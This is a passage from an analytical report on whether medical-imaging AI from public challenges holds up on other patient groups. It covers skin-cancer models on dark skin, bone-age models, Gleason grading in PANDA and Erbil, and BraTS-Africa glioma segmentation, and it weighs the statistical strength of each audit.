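### The Diverse Dermatology Images audit

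The most direct evidence on dark skin comes from outside the challenges. *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2022) introduced Diverse Dermatology Images, a test set of 656 photographs from Stanford's clinics. A biopsy had confirmed every diagnosis. The researchers took each patient's Fitzpatrick skin type from the notes of an in-person visit, and two dermatologists reviewed it.

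For each lesion on skin of type V or VI, the researchers looked for a match on skin of type I or II. Ideally, the two lesions had the same diagnosis, made within the same three-year period, and the patients were of the same sex and within ten years of each other in age. Where the researchers found no such match, they accepted a similar diagnosis and kept the ratio of cancers to benign lesions the same. This gave 207 images of dark skin with 48 cancers, and 208 images of light skin with 49 cancers. The other 241 images showed skin of types III and IV and were not matched.

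The researchers tested three models, none of which was a contest entry:

- They trained the HAM10000 model themselves, entirely on the collection of that name and therefore on challenge data.
- They also trained DeepDerm, following an earlier published model. Its data included ISIC images along with images from Stanford, Edinburgh and the web.
- ModelDerm, an online service, came from outside the contests. Its developers had trained it mostly on ordinary clinical photographs of White and Asian patients.

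All three did far worse than in their original tests, where their AUCs had been between 0.88 and 0.94. On the full Stanford set they scored 0.65 (ModelDerm), 0.56 (DeepDerm) and 0.67 (HAM10000). The results for the matched groups were:

| Reader | AUC, light skin | AUC, dark skin | Sensitivity, light skin | Sensitivity, dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.64 | 0.55 | 41% | 12% |
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 | 69% | 23% |
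| HAM10000 model | 0.72 | 0.57 | 2% | 6% |
| Three dermatologists, by majority vote | 0.75 | 0.62 | 84% | 40% |

The HAM10000 model classified almost every image as benign because the threshold that suited its original data did not suit these photographs. Its sensitivity therefore can't be used to compare its performance across skin tones, but its AUC, which does not depend on a threshold, was clearly lower for dark skin.

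Thresholds also explain part of the gap in the other two models. DeepDerm correctly classified 68% of benign lesions on dark skin but only 38% on light skin, so it was less likely to label a lesion on dark skin as cancer. A lower threshold for dark skin would catch more cancers but also cause more false alarms. However, DeepDerm's AUC on dark skin was 0.50, so no threshold would let it usefully distinguish cancers from benign lesions.

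### Could something other than skin tone explain the gap?

The differences in sensitivity are too large to put down to chance, even with fewer than 50 cancers per group. ModelDerm detected about 20 of 49 cancers on light skin (95% Wilson interval 28% to 55%) and 6 of 48 on dark skin (6% to 25%). For AUC, a rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that only the HAM10000 model's gap of 0.15 is clearly larger than chance would produce.

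The mix of diseases is a more serious problem. Matching kept the number of cancers almost equal between light and dark skin, but not the kinds. Common types such as melanoma and basal cell carcinoma made up 42 of the 49 cancers on light skin but only 16 of the 48 on dark skin. The rest of the cancers on dark skin were rare diseases, such as lymphomas of the skin, that seldom or never appeared in the models' training data. A model that diagnosed each disease equally well on all skin tones but was poor at rare ones would have looked biased on this test.

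Daneshjou and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on common diseases alone. ModelDerm's gap in AUC disappeared (0.68 for light skin and 0.70 for dark), but the gap remained for DeepDerm (0.64 and 0.55) and the HAM10000 model (0.75 and 0.62). These AUCs are very imprecise because the dark-skin images included only 16 cancers. DeepDerm's sensitivity is stronger evidence of a gap, because the model found about 30 of 42 common cancers on light skin and 5 of 16 on dark skin. Disease mix therefore explains part of the original gap, and perhaps most of it for ModelDerm, but probably not all of it for the two models trained on challenge data.

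The Stanford pictures were ordinary photographs, typically taken with a smartphone from about six inches away, whereas the HAM10000 model had trained only on dermoscopic images. This difference could account for much of the model's fall from 0.92 to 0.67. It explains the gap between light and dark skin less convincingly, because both groups had the same kind of photograph and the dermatologists found no significant difference in quality. Still, the audit could not show how well a dermoscopic model detects cancer in dermoscopic images of dark skin, which are the images a clinic would use it on.

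The gap in the dermatologists' performance between light and dark skin suggests that cancers on dark skin were harder to recognise from a photograph. If the test set had been labelled using the dermatologists' opinions instead of biopsies, many of those cancers would have been labelled benign, and models that missed them would have been scored as correct.

### Fine-tuning on the Stanford images

Daneshjou and colleagues then continued training DeepDerm and the HAM10000 model on the Stanford set, using 60% of the images for training, 20% for choosing the best version and 20% for testing. They repeated this with 20 random splits. They could not include ModelDerm because they had no access to its weights. DeepDerm's average AUC rose to 0.72 for light skin and 0.74 for dark, and the HAM10000 model's reached 0.74 and 0.77.

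Training DeepDerm on its original data with three methods designed to make models fairer had not closed the gap, so the new images seem to have made the difference. But each test split contained only about ten cancers on dark skin, from the same clinics as the training images. The result shows that the gap can be closed at Stanford, but it is not external validation. The images are also public now, so developers may have trained recent models on them. Benčević and colleagues, for instance, used them for their skin-tone network.

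### The trouble with skin-tone labels

The Fitzpatrick scale classifies skin by how it reacts to the sun, and people with the same type can differ widely in colour. In *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling*, Weir, Li and colleagues (2025) compared it with two colour charts and with a colorimeter, which measures colour at the skin's surface, in 64 New York patients spread almost evenly over the six Fitzpatrick types. Of the three scales, Fitzpatrick matched the measured colours worst. The Monk scale, a chart of ten shades, did somewhat better, and two raters who saw the patients in person agreed well when using it (kappa 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement).

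Agreement on skin tone is harder to reach from photographs. *Validity of two subjective skin tone scales*, a 2025 study of 90 hospital patients, found only moderate to low agreement between annotators who rated facial images on the Fitzpatrick and Monk scales.

Calculating skin tone from the pixels of a dermoscopic image works even worse. Weir and colleagues found almost no agreement between these calculations and the colorimeter, with coefficients between 0.00 and 0.19 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Benčević and colleagues reached 0.94 with their neural network, compared with 0.44 and 0.58 for two pixel-based methods. They trained the network on some of Weir's 64 patients and tested it on others. All 64 came from one hospital and had only benign lesions, so the network's accuracy elsewhere is unknown. It is still a better choice than pixel averages for finding the few dark-skinned patients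 in an old test set.

Researchers still estimate skin tone from image pixels because the old contests offer no other information about it. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) sorted ISIC 2017 images into skin-tone groups by the dominant colour of the healthy skin around each lesion. Errors in these estimates put patients in the wrong groups, which usually makes a real gap between groups look smaller.

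### Audits since 2025

Weir and colleagues also ran ADAE, the winner of the 2020 contest, on 587 dermoscopic images from their patients. This comes closer than the Stanford audit to testing a contest algorithm on the kind of image it was built for. ADAE's risk scores were similar for most skin tones but higher on average for shades 8 and 9 of the Monk scale, the darkest in the sample. All the lesions were presumed benign, so higher scores would mean more false alarms. In the Stanford audit, by contrast, ModelDerm and DeepDerm raised fewer false alarms on dark skin. However, only 38 of Weir's images showed the two darkest shades, and the researchers could not measure sensitivity without any cancers.

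*On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) used 603 dermoscopic images from New York, including 95 melanomas. The set had too few patients with skin types IV to VI to evaluate, and the skin-tone analysis covered only types I and II.

The best current estimate of the gap comes from *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a December 2025 meta-analysis. It found that the AUC was 0.07 lower on average for darker skin, a smaller gap than any of the three in the Stanford audit. The estimate combines studies of different kinds of image, so a hospital cannot use it to predict how a particular dermoscopic model will perform on its patients.

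Checking sensitivity to cancer on dark skin would require a test set of dermoscopic images with biopsy-confirmed cancers on dark skin, and neither the ISIC contests nor these audits provided one of useful size. Collecting it will be slow. A search of ten years of biopsies at Stanford produced 48 usable images of cancers on dark skin, fewer than the 86 needed to check sensitivity against a fixed 90% standard. Several hospitals would have to pool their cases. ISIC already has the archive and partner clinics to organise this, but it would need to recruit clinics with many dark-skinned patients.

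## Bone-age and prostate-biopsy contests retested on other patients

Researchers in several countries have collected X-rays and tissue slides from patients whom the bone-age and prostate-biopsy contests did not cover. Auditors of these models therefore have more test data than auditors of skin-cancer models, who still lack a suitable set of images.

### The 2017 bone-age contest

Bone age measures how mature a child's skeleton is. Doctors compare it with the child's actual age when they suspect a hormonal disorder or unusually early or late puberty. They usually estimate it by matching an X-ray of the left hand and wrist to the closest picture in the Greulich and Pyle atlas. The atlas uses X-rays taken in northern Ohio between 1931 and 1942, mostly of White, upper-middle-class children, according to *Agreement between three state-of-the-art deep learning bone age estimation models* (Somasundaram,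 Ayyala and colleagues, 2026).

The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) held a contest in 2017 to automate bone-age estimation. *The RSNA Pediatric Bone Age Machine Learning Challenge* (2018) reports that teams received 12,611 X-rays for training, 1,425 for validation and 200 for testing. The organisers ranked entries by average error, the average number of months by which an algorithm's estimate was above or below the reference bone age. Of the 260 individuals and teams that registered, 48 uploaded results. The five best entries had average errors between 4.2 and 4.5 months.

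RSNA says the data came from Stanford University and the University of Colorado. *Decoding the Past* (2026), which reuses the contest data to study prehistoric hand stencils, reports that all 200 test X-rays (100 of boys and 100 of girls) came from Stanford. Stanford had also supplied training images, so the contest did not provide external validation. The labels gave each child's bone age and sex, so results could be compared between boys and girls but not between racial groups.

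The winners, two radiology trainees in Toronto, founded a company called 16 Bit. RSNA reported that the company arranged to distribute the algorithm to hundreds of US hospitals, free for research use.

### Errors that change a diagnosis

*Generalizability and Bias in a Deep Learning Pediatric Bone Age Prediction Model* (Beheshtian, Putman and colleagues, 2023) tested the model that won the bone-age contest on 1,202 X-rays from the Digital Hand Atlas, a separate collection with varied demographics. The average error was 6.9 months, compared with 6.8 months on the contest's validation images, so by that measure the model passed external validation.

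The average error is a poor guide to how often the model would mislead a doctor. Santomartino, Putman and colleagues (2024) explain how the same research group defined a clinically significant error in *16Bit Deep Learning Bone Age Model (RSNA Pediatric Bone Age Challenge winner)*. A child's development counts as delayed or advanced if bone age is more than two standard deviations below or above actual age, and as normal otherwise. An error is clinically significant if it moves the child into a different category.

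Suppose the standard deviation at some age is 10 months, so the cut-off is 20. If a radiologist puts a child 19 months behind and the model's estimate is 22, an error of 3 months turns a normal result into a delayed one. If the radiologist finds no delay, an error of 15 months still leaves the result normal.

Beheshtian and colleagues found clinically significant errors in 194 of the 1,202 X-rays, or 16% (95% Wilson interval 14% to 18%). This figure cannot be calculated from the contest data, because the organisers did not supply the children's actual ages.

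In the atlas, the average error differed between age groups and between stages of puberty. On the contest's validation images, it was larger for girls than for boys. The University of Maryland, where the researchers worked, reports that clinically significant errors were more common in girls, in very young children and in those nearing adulthood.

The evidence on race is weaker. The model made clinically significant errors for 20% of Black children, 17% of Hispanic children and 14% of White children, but the differences were only borderline statistically significant. The atlas used as the test set has roughly 300 children in each of four ethnic groups, about half the 610 per group needed to detect a true difference between 20% and 14% with 80% probability.

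Splitting the children by both race and sex can reveal a gap that neither split shows clearly on its own. *Accuracy and self-validation of automated bone age determination* reported errors this way for BoneXpert, a commercial program that was not a contest entry, on 1,103 X-rays from Los Angeles. The typical error (root mean square, which gives large errors extra weight) was 0.57 years for girls overall and 0.53 for boys, but 0.75 for African-American girls and between 0.48 and 0.52 for the other three groups of girls. This gap arose even though BoneXpert's developers had used these X-rays, including those of African-American girls, in training.

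The Maryland group also altered the X-rays to imitate variations in clinics. AuntMinnie's *New study questions reliability of bone age AI* (2022) reported that turning the atlas images upside down raised the winning model's average error from 6.9 to 45.2 months. Changes in brightness and contrast also increased the error. The researchers acknowledged that some of the alterations were extreme, but a hospital that exports its X-rays differently could get worse results than those in the audit. 16 Bit has since moved its product to a paid platform, and the version the researchers tested is no longer public, so a hospital buying the product today would have to test it again.

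### Retests in São Paulo and Cincinnati

Serpa, Elias Neto and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of a deep learning algorithm for bone age estimation*, tested the bone-age contest's third-placed model on 714 X-rays from their hospital in São Paulo. The model's average error was 7.68 months, up from 4.38 in the contest.

Differences between Brazilian and US children may explain part of the increase, but differences in labelling probably explain much of it. Six radiologists contributed to the contest's test labels, while one radiologist with three years' experience labelled the São Paulo images. The winning model's results within the contest fit this explanation. Its error was 4.2 months on the test images and 6.8 months on the validation images, whose labels came from routine clinical reports.

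Serpa and colleagues found no significant difference in the model's error by sex (7.55 months for girls and 7.82 for boys) or by race (7.25 for White children, 7.85 for mixed-race children and 6.32 for Black children). The sex comparison is fairly reassuring because each group had about 350 children, but the race comparison is not, since only 23 of the children were Black and the records gave no race for 137. Error differed significantly only by age, at 8.43 months in the younger half and 6.41 in the older half, and the model tended to overestimate bone age in younger children. Only six children were under three, so the hospital could not check the very young children for whom the Maryland group had found more errors.

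Adding local children to the training data may not be enough. *Automatic bone age assessment*, a Turkish study, trained a model on Turkish X-rays and public ones, including the contest's. The model's average error was 7 months on the public test images and 11.5 months on the Turkish ones. A model trained only on Turkish X-rays had an average error of 12.7 months on the Turkish images, so a shortage of Turkish children in the training data cannot fully explain the higher error. The Turkish labels may have been less consistent.

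The largest test came from Cincinnati. Somasundaram and colleagues ran three models trained on the contest data on normal X-rays of 7,189 children who had come in with hand injuries. They compared each estimate with the child's actual age. All three models overestimated it on average, by more for Black and Hispanic children:

| Average overestimate, in months | White | Black | Non-Hispanic | Hispanic |
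|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cincinnati model | 2.4 | 5.3 | 3.1 | 8.2 |
| MedImageInsight model | 4.0 | 6.2 | 4.4 | 10.2 |
| Stanford model | 6.2 | 9.3 | 6.9 | 11.8 |

With 1,594 Black and 5,182 White children, the racial difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But comparing the models' estimates with the children's actual ages does not measure the models' accuracy, because a healthy child's bone age can differ from their actual age. On the contest's test images, the same models' estimates had exceeded the experts' readings by only 0.04 to 3.7 months. Somasundaram and colleagues think that children today mature earlier than the Ohio children in the atlas did, in which case a radiologist using the atlas would overestimate their age too. Without radiologists' readings of the Cincinnati X-rays, nobody can tell how much of the racial difference comes from the children and how much from the models.

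Either way, the difference affects diagnosis. If Black children's bone age tends to be further ahead of the atlas, more of them are close to the cut-off for advanced development, and an error of ordinary size will push more of them across it. This could account for some of the difference between 20% and 14% in the Maryland audit even if the model is equally accurate on every group's X-rays. Improving the model alone would not fix that, because someone would have to revise the reference standard.

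### Measuring agreement with weighted kappa

Prostate cancer is harder to label because pathologists often disagree on its grade. A pathologist examines thin tissue samples under a microscope and gives any cancer a Gleason score based on its growth patterns. The scores translate into five grade groups, from 1 (least aggressive) to 5, which guide treatment. *Validation of an AI-based end-to-end model for prostate pathology* (2026) cites a Dutch study of 35,258 patients that found substantial inconsistencies in grading between laboratories and between pathologists in the same laboratory.

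Researchers therefore measure how closely an algorithm agrees with pathologists, and compare this with how closely pathologists agree with one another. The usual statistic is Cohen's quadratically weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − [Σ (*i* − *j*)² *O*ᵢⱼ] / [Σ (*i* − *j*)² *E*ᵢⱼ]

Here *O*ᵢⱼ is the share of slides that one reader placed in grade *i* and the other in grade *j*, with benign tissue counted as grade 0. *E*ᵢⱼ is the share expected if the two readers' grades were unrelated but each reader still used each grade equally often as in the actual readings. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Because the formula squares the difference between grades, calling a benign slide grade 5 counts 25 times as much as calling it grade 1.

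Kappa also depends on the mix of slides. Suppose two readers grade 100 cancers, and each calls half of them grade 2 and half grade 3. They agree on 80 and differ by one grade on 20. The average squared difference is 0.2, the average expected by chance is 0.5, and kappa is 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.60. Then add 100 benign slides that both readers correctly score as 0. The average squared difference falls to 0.1, the average expected by chance rises to 3.375, and kappa rises to 0.97, even though the readers are no better at grading cancer.

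The same algorithm could also look excellent or mediocre depending on which pathologist set the reference. *A deep learning system for prostate cancer diagnosis and grading*, from India, reports agreement of 0.89 between two specialists in urological pathology, 0.69 between two general pathologists, and only 0.50 to 0.59 between a specialist and a generalist.

### PANDA's tests in Europe and the United States

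PANDA, the Prostate cANcer graDe Assessment challenge, ran on Kaggle from April to July 2020. Bulten, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) report in *Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and Gleason grading of prostate cancer* that 1,290 developers in 1,010 teams took part. The teams trained their algorithms on 10,616 biopsies from Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands and the Karolinska Institutet in Sweden, and were ranked on another 545 from the same two centres.

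After the contest, the organisers ran a test closer to an audit. They chose 15 teams from 33 applicants, using a procedure they had announced beforehand. They rebuilt each team's algorithm on two computer systems and checked its results against the leaderboard to make sure nobody had altered it since. Then they ran the algorithms on 741 biopsies from the United States and 330 from Karolinska University Hospital. Different laboratories had prepared and scanned these slides, and the teams had no information about them.

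In the results below, kappa is the average for the 15 algorithms. Sensitivity and specificity are for one representative algorithm, which the organisers chose because its average of the two was the median.

| Test set | Kappa with specialists | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest centres | 0.931 | 99.7% | 92.9% |
| United States | 0.862 | 98.6% | 75.2% |
| Karolinska University Hospital | 0.868 | 97.7% | 84.3% |

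Kappa remained high in the United States, but the representative algorithm classified about a quarter of the 254 benign biopsies as cancer. That is about 63 false positives, compared with 18 at the error rate from the contest centres. Most such mistakes put a benign biopsy in grade group 1, which lowers kappa very little even though it would give the patient a false diagnosis of cancer.

A comparison of the algorithms with 20 US general pathologists, on 237 of the US biopsies, shows that similar kappas can conceal different error rates. The algorithms' average agreement with the specialists was 0.828 and the pathologists' was 0.820. However, the representative algorithm missed fewer cancers than the representative pathologist (sensitivity of 96.4% versus 91.9%) and raised far more false alarms (specificity of 75.0% versus 95.0%).

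One likely cause is the threshold, which teams had to set using only European slides. Bulten and colleagues suggest recalibrating with a sample from each new site. A hospital that does this would need different local slides for the audit.

The patients came from countries with mostly White populations, and the organisers did not have demographic data for every set. The US result therefore cannot show whether the algorithms work equally well for Black and White Americans.

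Other researchers later tested five of the top PANDA algorithms and two commercial ones on slides they crowdsourced from varied places. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Based Gleason Grading Algorithms "in the Wild"* (2024), kappa between pairs of pathologists ranged from 0.777 to 0.916, and kappa between algorithms and pathologists ranged from 0.617 to 0.900. The ranges overlap, but the lowest agreement between an algorithm and a pathologist was well below the lowest between two pathologists. The commercial algorithms did as well as the PANDA ones or better.

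### Biopsies from Erbil

The clearest test outside Europe and North America is *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (Muhammad Ali, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), which used biopsies from a private hospital in Erbil, in the Kurdistan region of Iraq. It included every eligible case from mid-2013 to mid-2024, a total of 339 slides from 185 patients. The stain on older slides had faded, so the researchers cut fresh sections from the stored tissue. In Sweden, they scanned every slide on three machines, which were high-volume scanners from Hamamatsu and Leica and a cheap compact model from Grundium.

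None of the three models they tested was a PANDA entry. Researchers at Karolinska built one specifically for prostate biopsies. The other two used UNI and Virchow2, general pathology models pre-trained on North American data. All three were trained to grade using 51,247 Swedish and Norwegian slides. The study is linked to the contest through Karolinska, which supplied about half of PANDA's training slides, and Kimmo Kartasalo, who worked on both. The results are therefore evidence about models like PANDA's, and the contest algorithms themselves might do better or worse in Erbil.

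The main comparison was with an Iraqi pathologist who had 22 years' experience:

| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Kappa, all slides | Kappa, cancers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karolinska model | 97.1% | 94.5% | 0.869 | 0.640 |
| UNI | 98.3% | 85.4% | 0.788 | 0.663 |
| Virchow2 | 98.9% | 88.4% | 0.848 | 0.619 |

Earlier tests at ten European sites found sensitivities of 90% to 100% and specificities of 87% to 97%. Only UNI's specificity fell outside those ranges, and only slightly. The sensitivities were measured on 175 slides with cancer, about twice the 86 cases needed to check a model against a fixed 90% standard, but many patients contributed two slides. On this evidence, the models detected cancer about as well in Erbil as in Europe.

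The Erbil slides may have been easier for the models, though. Only 7 of the 175 cancer slides (4%) were in grade group 1, compared with 51% of the cancers in PANDA's US set, and grade group 1 is where PANDA's algorithms most often went wrong. Each Erbil slide also held about six tissue samples, which gave a model several chances to find the cancer. The same models could have a lower sensitivity at a hospital that sees many grade group 1 cancers.

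Muhammad Ali and colleagues then compared the models with pathologists on 59 slides that two Iraqi pathologists and one Norwegian had all graded. Average kappa was 0.801 between models and pathologists (95% interval 0.61 to 0.90) and 0.799 among the pathologists (0.64 to 0.91). With so few slides, the intervals are wide, and the models could be noticeably worse or better than the pathologists. The comparison also pools all three models, so a weak one could go unnoticed.

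The researchers separately counted serious errors, defined as benign slides that a model placed in grade group 2 or higher and cancers of grade group 2 or higher that it called benign. Measured against both Iraqi pathologists, the Karolinska model made five such errors on 337 slides, Virchow2 made seven and UNI made 16. The Norwegian pathologist re-examined the nine slides on which at least two models had failed, and by his reading, most of these no longer counted as serious errors. But he reviewed only slides already counted as errors, so the review could only lower the error counts. He would have ordered a further laboratory test on all nine before making a diagnosis.

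The choice of scanner made little difference. Each model's grade groups agreed closely across scanners, with an average kappa above 0.90, and the compact scanner gave results close to those of the larger ones. Many laboratories still use only glass slides and cannot justify the cost of going digital before they know whether AI would help them, but they could use a compact scanner to run an audit first.

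Muhammad Ali and colleagues suggest that good prostate models are robust to demographic differences and that poorer countries may be able to use them without extensive retraining. Data from one private hospital are too little evidence for such a broad claim, especially as patients who cannot afford private care may present with different disease. The result still deserves as much attention as a failure would. In their literature search, the researchers found only two earlier studies with data from the Middle East, one from Iran and one from Israel. If only audits that find a problem are published, hospitals in the region will overestimate the risk and may reject tools that would help their patients.

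The team has released the scans and all three pathologists' grades as *The PAR dataset*, which contains 1,017 images. Most of the 15 PANDA algorithms are free for research use, and all predate the release, so other researchers could run them on the Erbil slides as an independent test.

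## BraTS-Africa: a contest on brain scans from Nigeria

In the bone-age and prostate contests, most tests on other populations came after the ranking. Organisers of a brain-imaging contest built it around an under-represented population.

The Brain Tumor Segmentation challenge (BraTS) has run every year since 2012. Teams write algorithms that outline gliomas, the most common type of tumour that starts in the brain, on MRI scans. Doctors can use the outlines to measure a tumour and plan treatment. Most of the scans came from well-equipped hospitals in high-income countries. In 2023 the organisers added BraTS-Africa, a contest using scans from patients in sub-Saharan Africa.

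Adewole, Rudie and colleagues (2023) give the reasons for the contest in *The Brain Tumor Segmentation (BraTS) Challenge 2023*. Between 1990 and 2016, death rates from glioma fell by 10% to 30% in the Global North but rose by about 25% in sub-Saharan Africa. The organisers expected AI tools to widen this gap if developers left African patients out, and did not know whether existing algorithms would work on the region's scans.

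### Collecting, labelling and scoring the scans

The organisers' design document for 2024, *The Brain Tumor Segmentation (BraTS) Cluster of Challenges*, lists seven sources of scans. Three are in Lagos: Crestview Radiology, Lagos University Teaching Hospital and Lagos State University Teaching Hospital. The others are the National Hospital in Abuja, Aminu Kano Teaching Hospital, Lily Hospital in Benin and Medhub Africa, which supplied scans from several machines. *BraTS-Africa Advances Inclusive Medical AI* (2026), from DQBM, a University of Zurich department that helped organise the contest, also counts seven centres and places them all in Nigeria. However, *Advancing Precision*, a review of BraTS datasets, mentions contributors from Tanzania and Ghana in 2024.

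Each case consists of four MRI scans of one patient, taken before surgery. Two are T1-weighted, one taken before and one after an injection of contrast agent. The third is T2-weighted, and the fourth, called FLAIR, suppresses the signal from fluid so that swelling around a tumour stands out. The organisers aligned the scans, resampled them to 1 mm resolution and removed the skull from the images.

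Three earlier BraTS algorithms, nnU-Net, DeepScan and DeepMedic, produced a first draft of each outline. Volunteer radiologists corrected the draft, and senior radiologists either approved the result or sent it back. This saves scarce expert time, but the finished labels may retain some systematic patterns from the algorithms' drafts. An entry built on nnU-Net could score well partly because its outlines resemble the draft. The organisers kept one approved outline per patient, so nobody can use these labels to measure how far experts disagree.

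The 2023 design called for 70% of the patients in the training set, 10% in the validation set and 20% in the test set. Amod, Smith and colleagues, who entered the contest, report in *Bridging the Gap* (2023) that the sets actually contained 60, 15 and 20 patients.

Teams submitted their algorithms as containers for the organisers to run on the hidden test patients. The main measures were the Dice score and the version of the Hausdorff distance that drops the largest 5% of distances. The organisers applied them to three regions:

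- The enhancing tumour is the active part that lights up after the contrast injection.
- The tumour core adds dead and other non-enhancing tissue, and is roughly what a surgeon would remove.
- The whole tumour adds the surrounding swelling and invaded tissue.

They then added up each team's ranks across the measures. An algorithm that produced no result for a patient received a Dice score of 0 and a distance equal to the diagonal of the image, about 373 mm.

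### Scanners and late diagnosis

Six of the seven centres used 1.5-tesla scanners, whereas standard BraTS scans come from a mix of 1.5-tesla and stronger 3-tesla machines. A stronger magnet generally allows a sharper image in the same scanning time.

*Detector-Stage Failures Account for Most of the Increase in the External Deficit* (Kaşkaya and Şen, 2026) compared 95 African glioma patients with 24 patients from standard BraTS data and 39 from a hospital in Spain. The African centres had scanned in slices 3 to 5 mm thick, so resampling to 1 mm could not restore detail between the slices. Tumours also stood out less from healthy brain on FLAIR in the African scans, with a median contrast index of 1.32, against 2.00 in the standard data and 2.15 in the Spanish data. They stood out more, however, on the T1 scans taken after the contrast injection.

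The African patients' tumours were also larger, with a median volume of 163 cm³, against 100 cm³ in the standard data and 111 cm³ in Spain. This fits the organisers' account that patients in the region often reach a specialist late. But the larger volumes could also come from annotators drawing more generous outlines, and Kaşkaya and Şen could not tell the two explanations apart.

The same outlining error lowers the Dice score less on a large structure than on a small one, so algorithms score slightly better on the larger structures in the African scans. An outline 2 mm inside the true edge all round scores 0.91 on a sphere of 163 cm³ and 0.89 on one of 100 cm³.

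The organisers suspected that gliomatosis cerebri, a pattern in which glioma spreads diffusely through the brain, is more common in the region. The standard scans used to train algorithms may include few such cases. The contest data cannot confirm that the pattern is more common because the diagnoses were presumed from the scans and not confirmed with tissue samples.

### Did the algorithms improve between 2023 and 2024?

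*Brain tumor segmentation in Sub-Saharan Africa patient population* (Adewole, Rudie and colleagues, 2026) covers both years. The data came from 115 adults with glioma. Nine teams with members from 12 countries qualified for the ranking in 2023, and six teams from seven countries qualified in 2024. Compared with 2023, the six ranked methods of 2024 had a Dice score 9.4% higher and a boundary distance 57% lower. The 2024 winners were from Children's National, a hospital in Washington, and the Polytechnic University of Madrid. They adapted their models to the African data and combined several of them, according to Children's National's *AI for good*.

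According to DQBM, the improvement demonstrates the value of region-specific data. That conclusion would follow only if both years used the same test patients and scoring, and the teams differed mainly in their training data.

Scoring in 2023 was probably similar to scoring in 2024. The 2024 document specifies lesion-wise scores, which rate each separate piece of tumour. A patient with two lesions, one outlined with a Dice score of 0.90 and the other missed, scores 0.45. The 2023 design paper does not mention lesion-wise scoring, but the contest's system gave Amod and colleagues lesion-wise scores that year.

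It is much less clear whether the test patients were the same. For 2024 the organisers planned 120 training, 40 validation and 60 test cases, half of them carried over from 2023, which would have made half of the test patients new. But the two contests together used only 115 patients, not 220. If the 115 include all 95 patients from 2023, only 20 were new in 2024, and the organisers could have put them in any of the three sets. The abstract of the 2026 paper reports the gain but does not identify the test patients of either year.

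One completely missed tumour also adds almost 19 mm to the average boundary distance in a test set of 20 patients. The 2023 runner-up averaged 39 mm on the validation patients, so one fewer miss in a test set of 20 could roughly halve such a figure, even if the other 19 outlines stayed the same. The number of teams also fell from nine to six, and the average across teams would improve if the weaker ones did not take part. The reported gain is therefore poor evidence that algorithms became better at outlining tumours in Nigerian patients, and even weaker evidence of the cause.

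### How the 115 patients relate to the public dataset

In 2025 the organisers published a dataset of scans from 146 patients. Adewole's dataset paper describes it as the first annotated public brain-imaging dataset from an African population, with all the scans from institutions in Nigeria. Of the 146 patients, 95 had gliomas and 51 had other tumours. The two contests used 115 patients, all with gliomas, so the dataset has more patients overall but fewer with gliomas.

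There are two plausible explanations for the missing 20. The organisers had planned to publish only the training and validation data, so they may have held back a test set of 20 patients. Alternatively, the 95 published gliomas may be the 95 from the 2023 contest, with another 20 added for 2024. In that case, the 2023 test data are now public.

Kaşkaya and Şen found no explanation in the source papers of how the 95 published gliomas relate to the 95 in the contest. An auditor who wants to use the contest's test set would need to ask the organisers for a list to find out whether the set is still secret.

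### Training on African scans, standard scans or both

Amod and colleagues rebuilt the algorithm that came second in BraTS 2022 and trained four versions of it. They trained one on only the contest's 60 African training scans, one on 1,251 standard BraTS scans, and one on both sets together. For the fourth, they took the version trained on standard scans and fine-tuned it, meaning they continued its training on the African scans.

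The contest's system then scored all four on the 15 African validation patients:

| Training scans | Dice, average of three regions | Dice, whole tumour | Boundary distance, enhancing tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 African | 0.59 | 0.61 | 138 mm |
| 1,251 standard | 0.80 | 0.75 | 19 mm |
| Both together | 0.79 | 0.77 | 34 mm |
| Standard, then African | 0.82 | 0.91 | 59 mm |

Sixty scans were too few to train this algorithm from scratch. Adding them to the standard scans hardly helped, probably because they made up less than 5% of the mixture. Fine-tuning greatly improved the outline of the whole tumour, which includes the swelling that is hard to see on low-contrast scans. But it made the outline of the enhancing tumour worse, lowering the Dice score from 0.83 to about 0.76. A surgeon mainly interested in this active part of the tumour might have been better off using the algorithm without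 fine-tuning.

Amod and colleagues entered the fine-tuned version, which came second on the 20 test patients. They also tested the standard-trained version on the ordinary BraTS validation set of 219 patients, where it averaged 0.80, the same as on the African patients. It did worse on whole tumours in the African patients (0.75 against 0.80) and better on enhancing tumours (0.83 against 0.78). Their conclusion that current models cannot go straight into use on scans from sub-Saharan Africa is stronger than these results support.

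With only 15 patients, neither difference is reliable. The African whole-tumour score of 0.75 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.61 to 0.89. A single patient could change the comparison between training methods. When Amod and colleagues left out one patient whose tumour core no version had outlined well, the fine-tuned version's average rose by 2.4 points, which is more than its lead over the standard-trained version.

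The training was also unequal. Because the team was short of computing time, it trained the standard version once, on one split of the data, but fine-tuned five models on different splits. Some of the improvement may come from using five models.

Later work has not settled on one training method. *Brain Tumor Segmentation in Sub-Sahara Africa with Advanced Transformer and ConvNet Methods* (2025) found that adding standard scans did not improve results for every tumour region over training on African scans alone. The winners of the 2025 contest altered their training images to create more variety and combined several models. *How We Won BraTS-SSA 2025* (2025) reports their lesion-wise Dice score as 0.86 and their surface score, which measures how closely the predicted boundary follows the expert's, as 0.81. Amod and colleagues reached 0.82 in 2023 on just 15 validation patients, so the rise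 to 0.86 is weak evidence of progress.

### Testing models without African training data

A hospital in Lagos that buys a finished product will usually run it as supplied. Kaşkaya and Şen came closest to auditing that situation in October 2026, when they tested two systems on the 95 published African gliomas without training either on African scans.

In the first system, a detector draws a box around the tumour on each slice of the scan, and a second program outlines the tumour inside the box. The system's Dice score for the whole tumour was 0.86 on the 24 standard patients and 0.76 on the African ones. A few patients accounted for most of the drop. For the median African patient, using the detector's boxes instead of perfect ones lowered the score by only 0.016.

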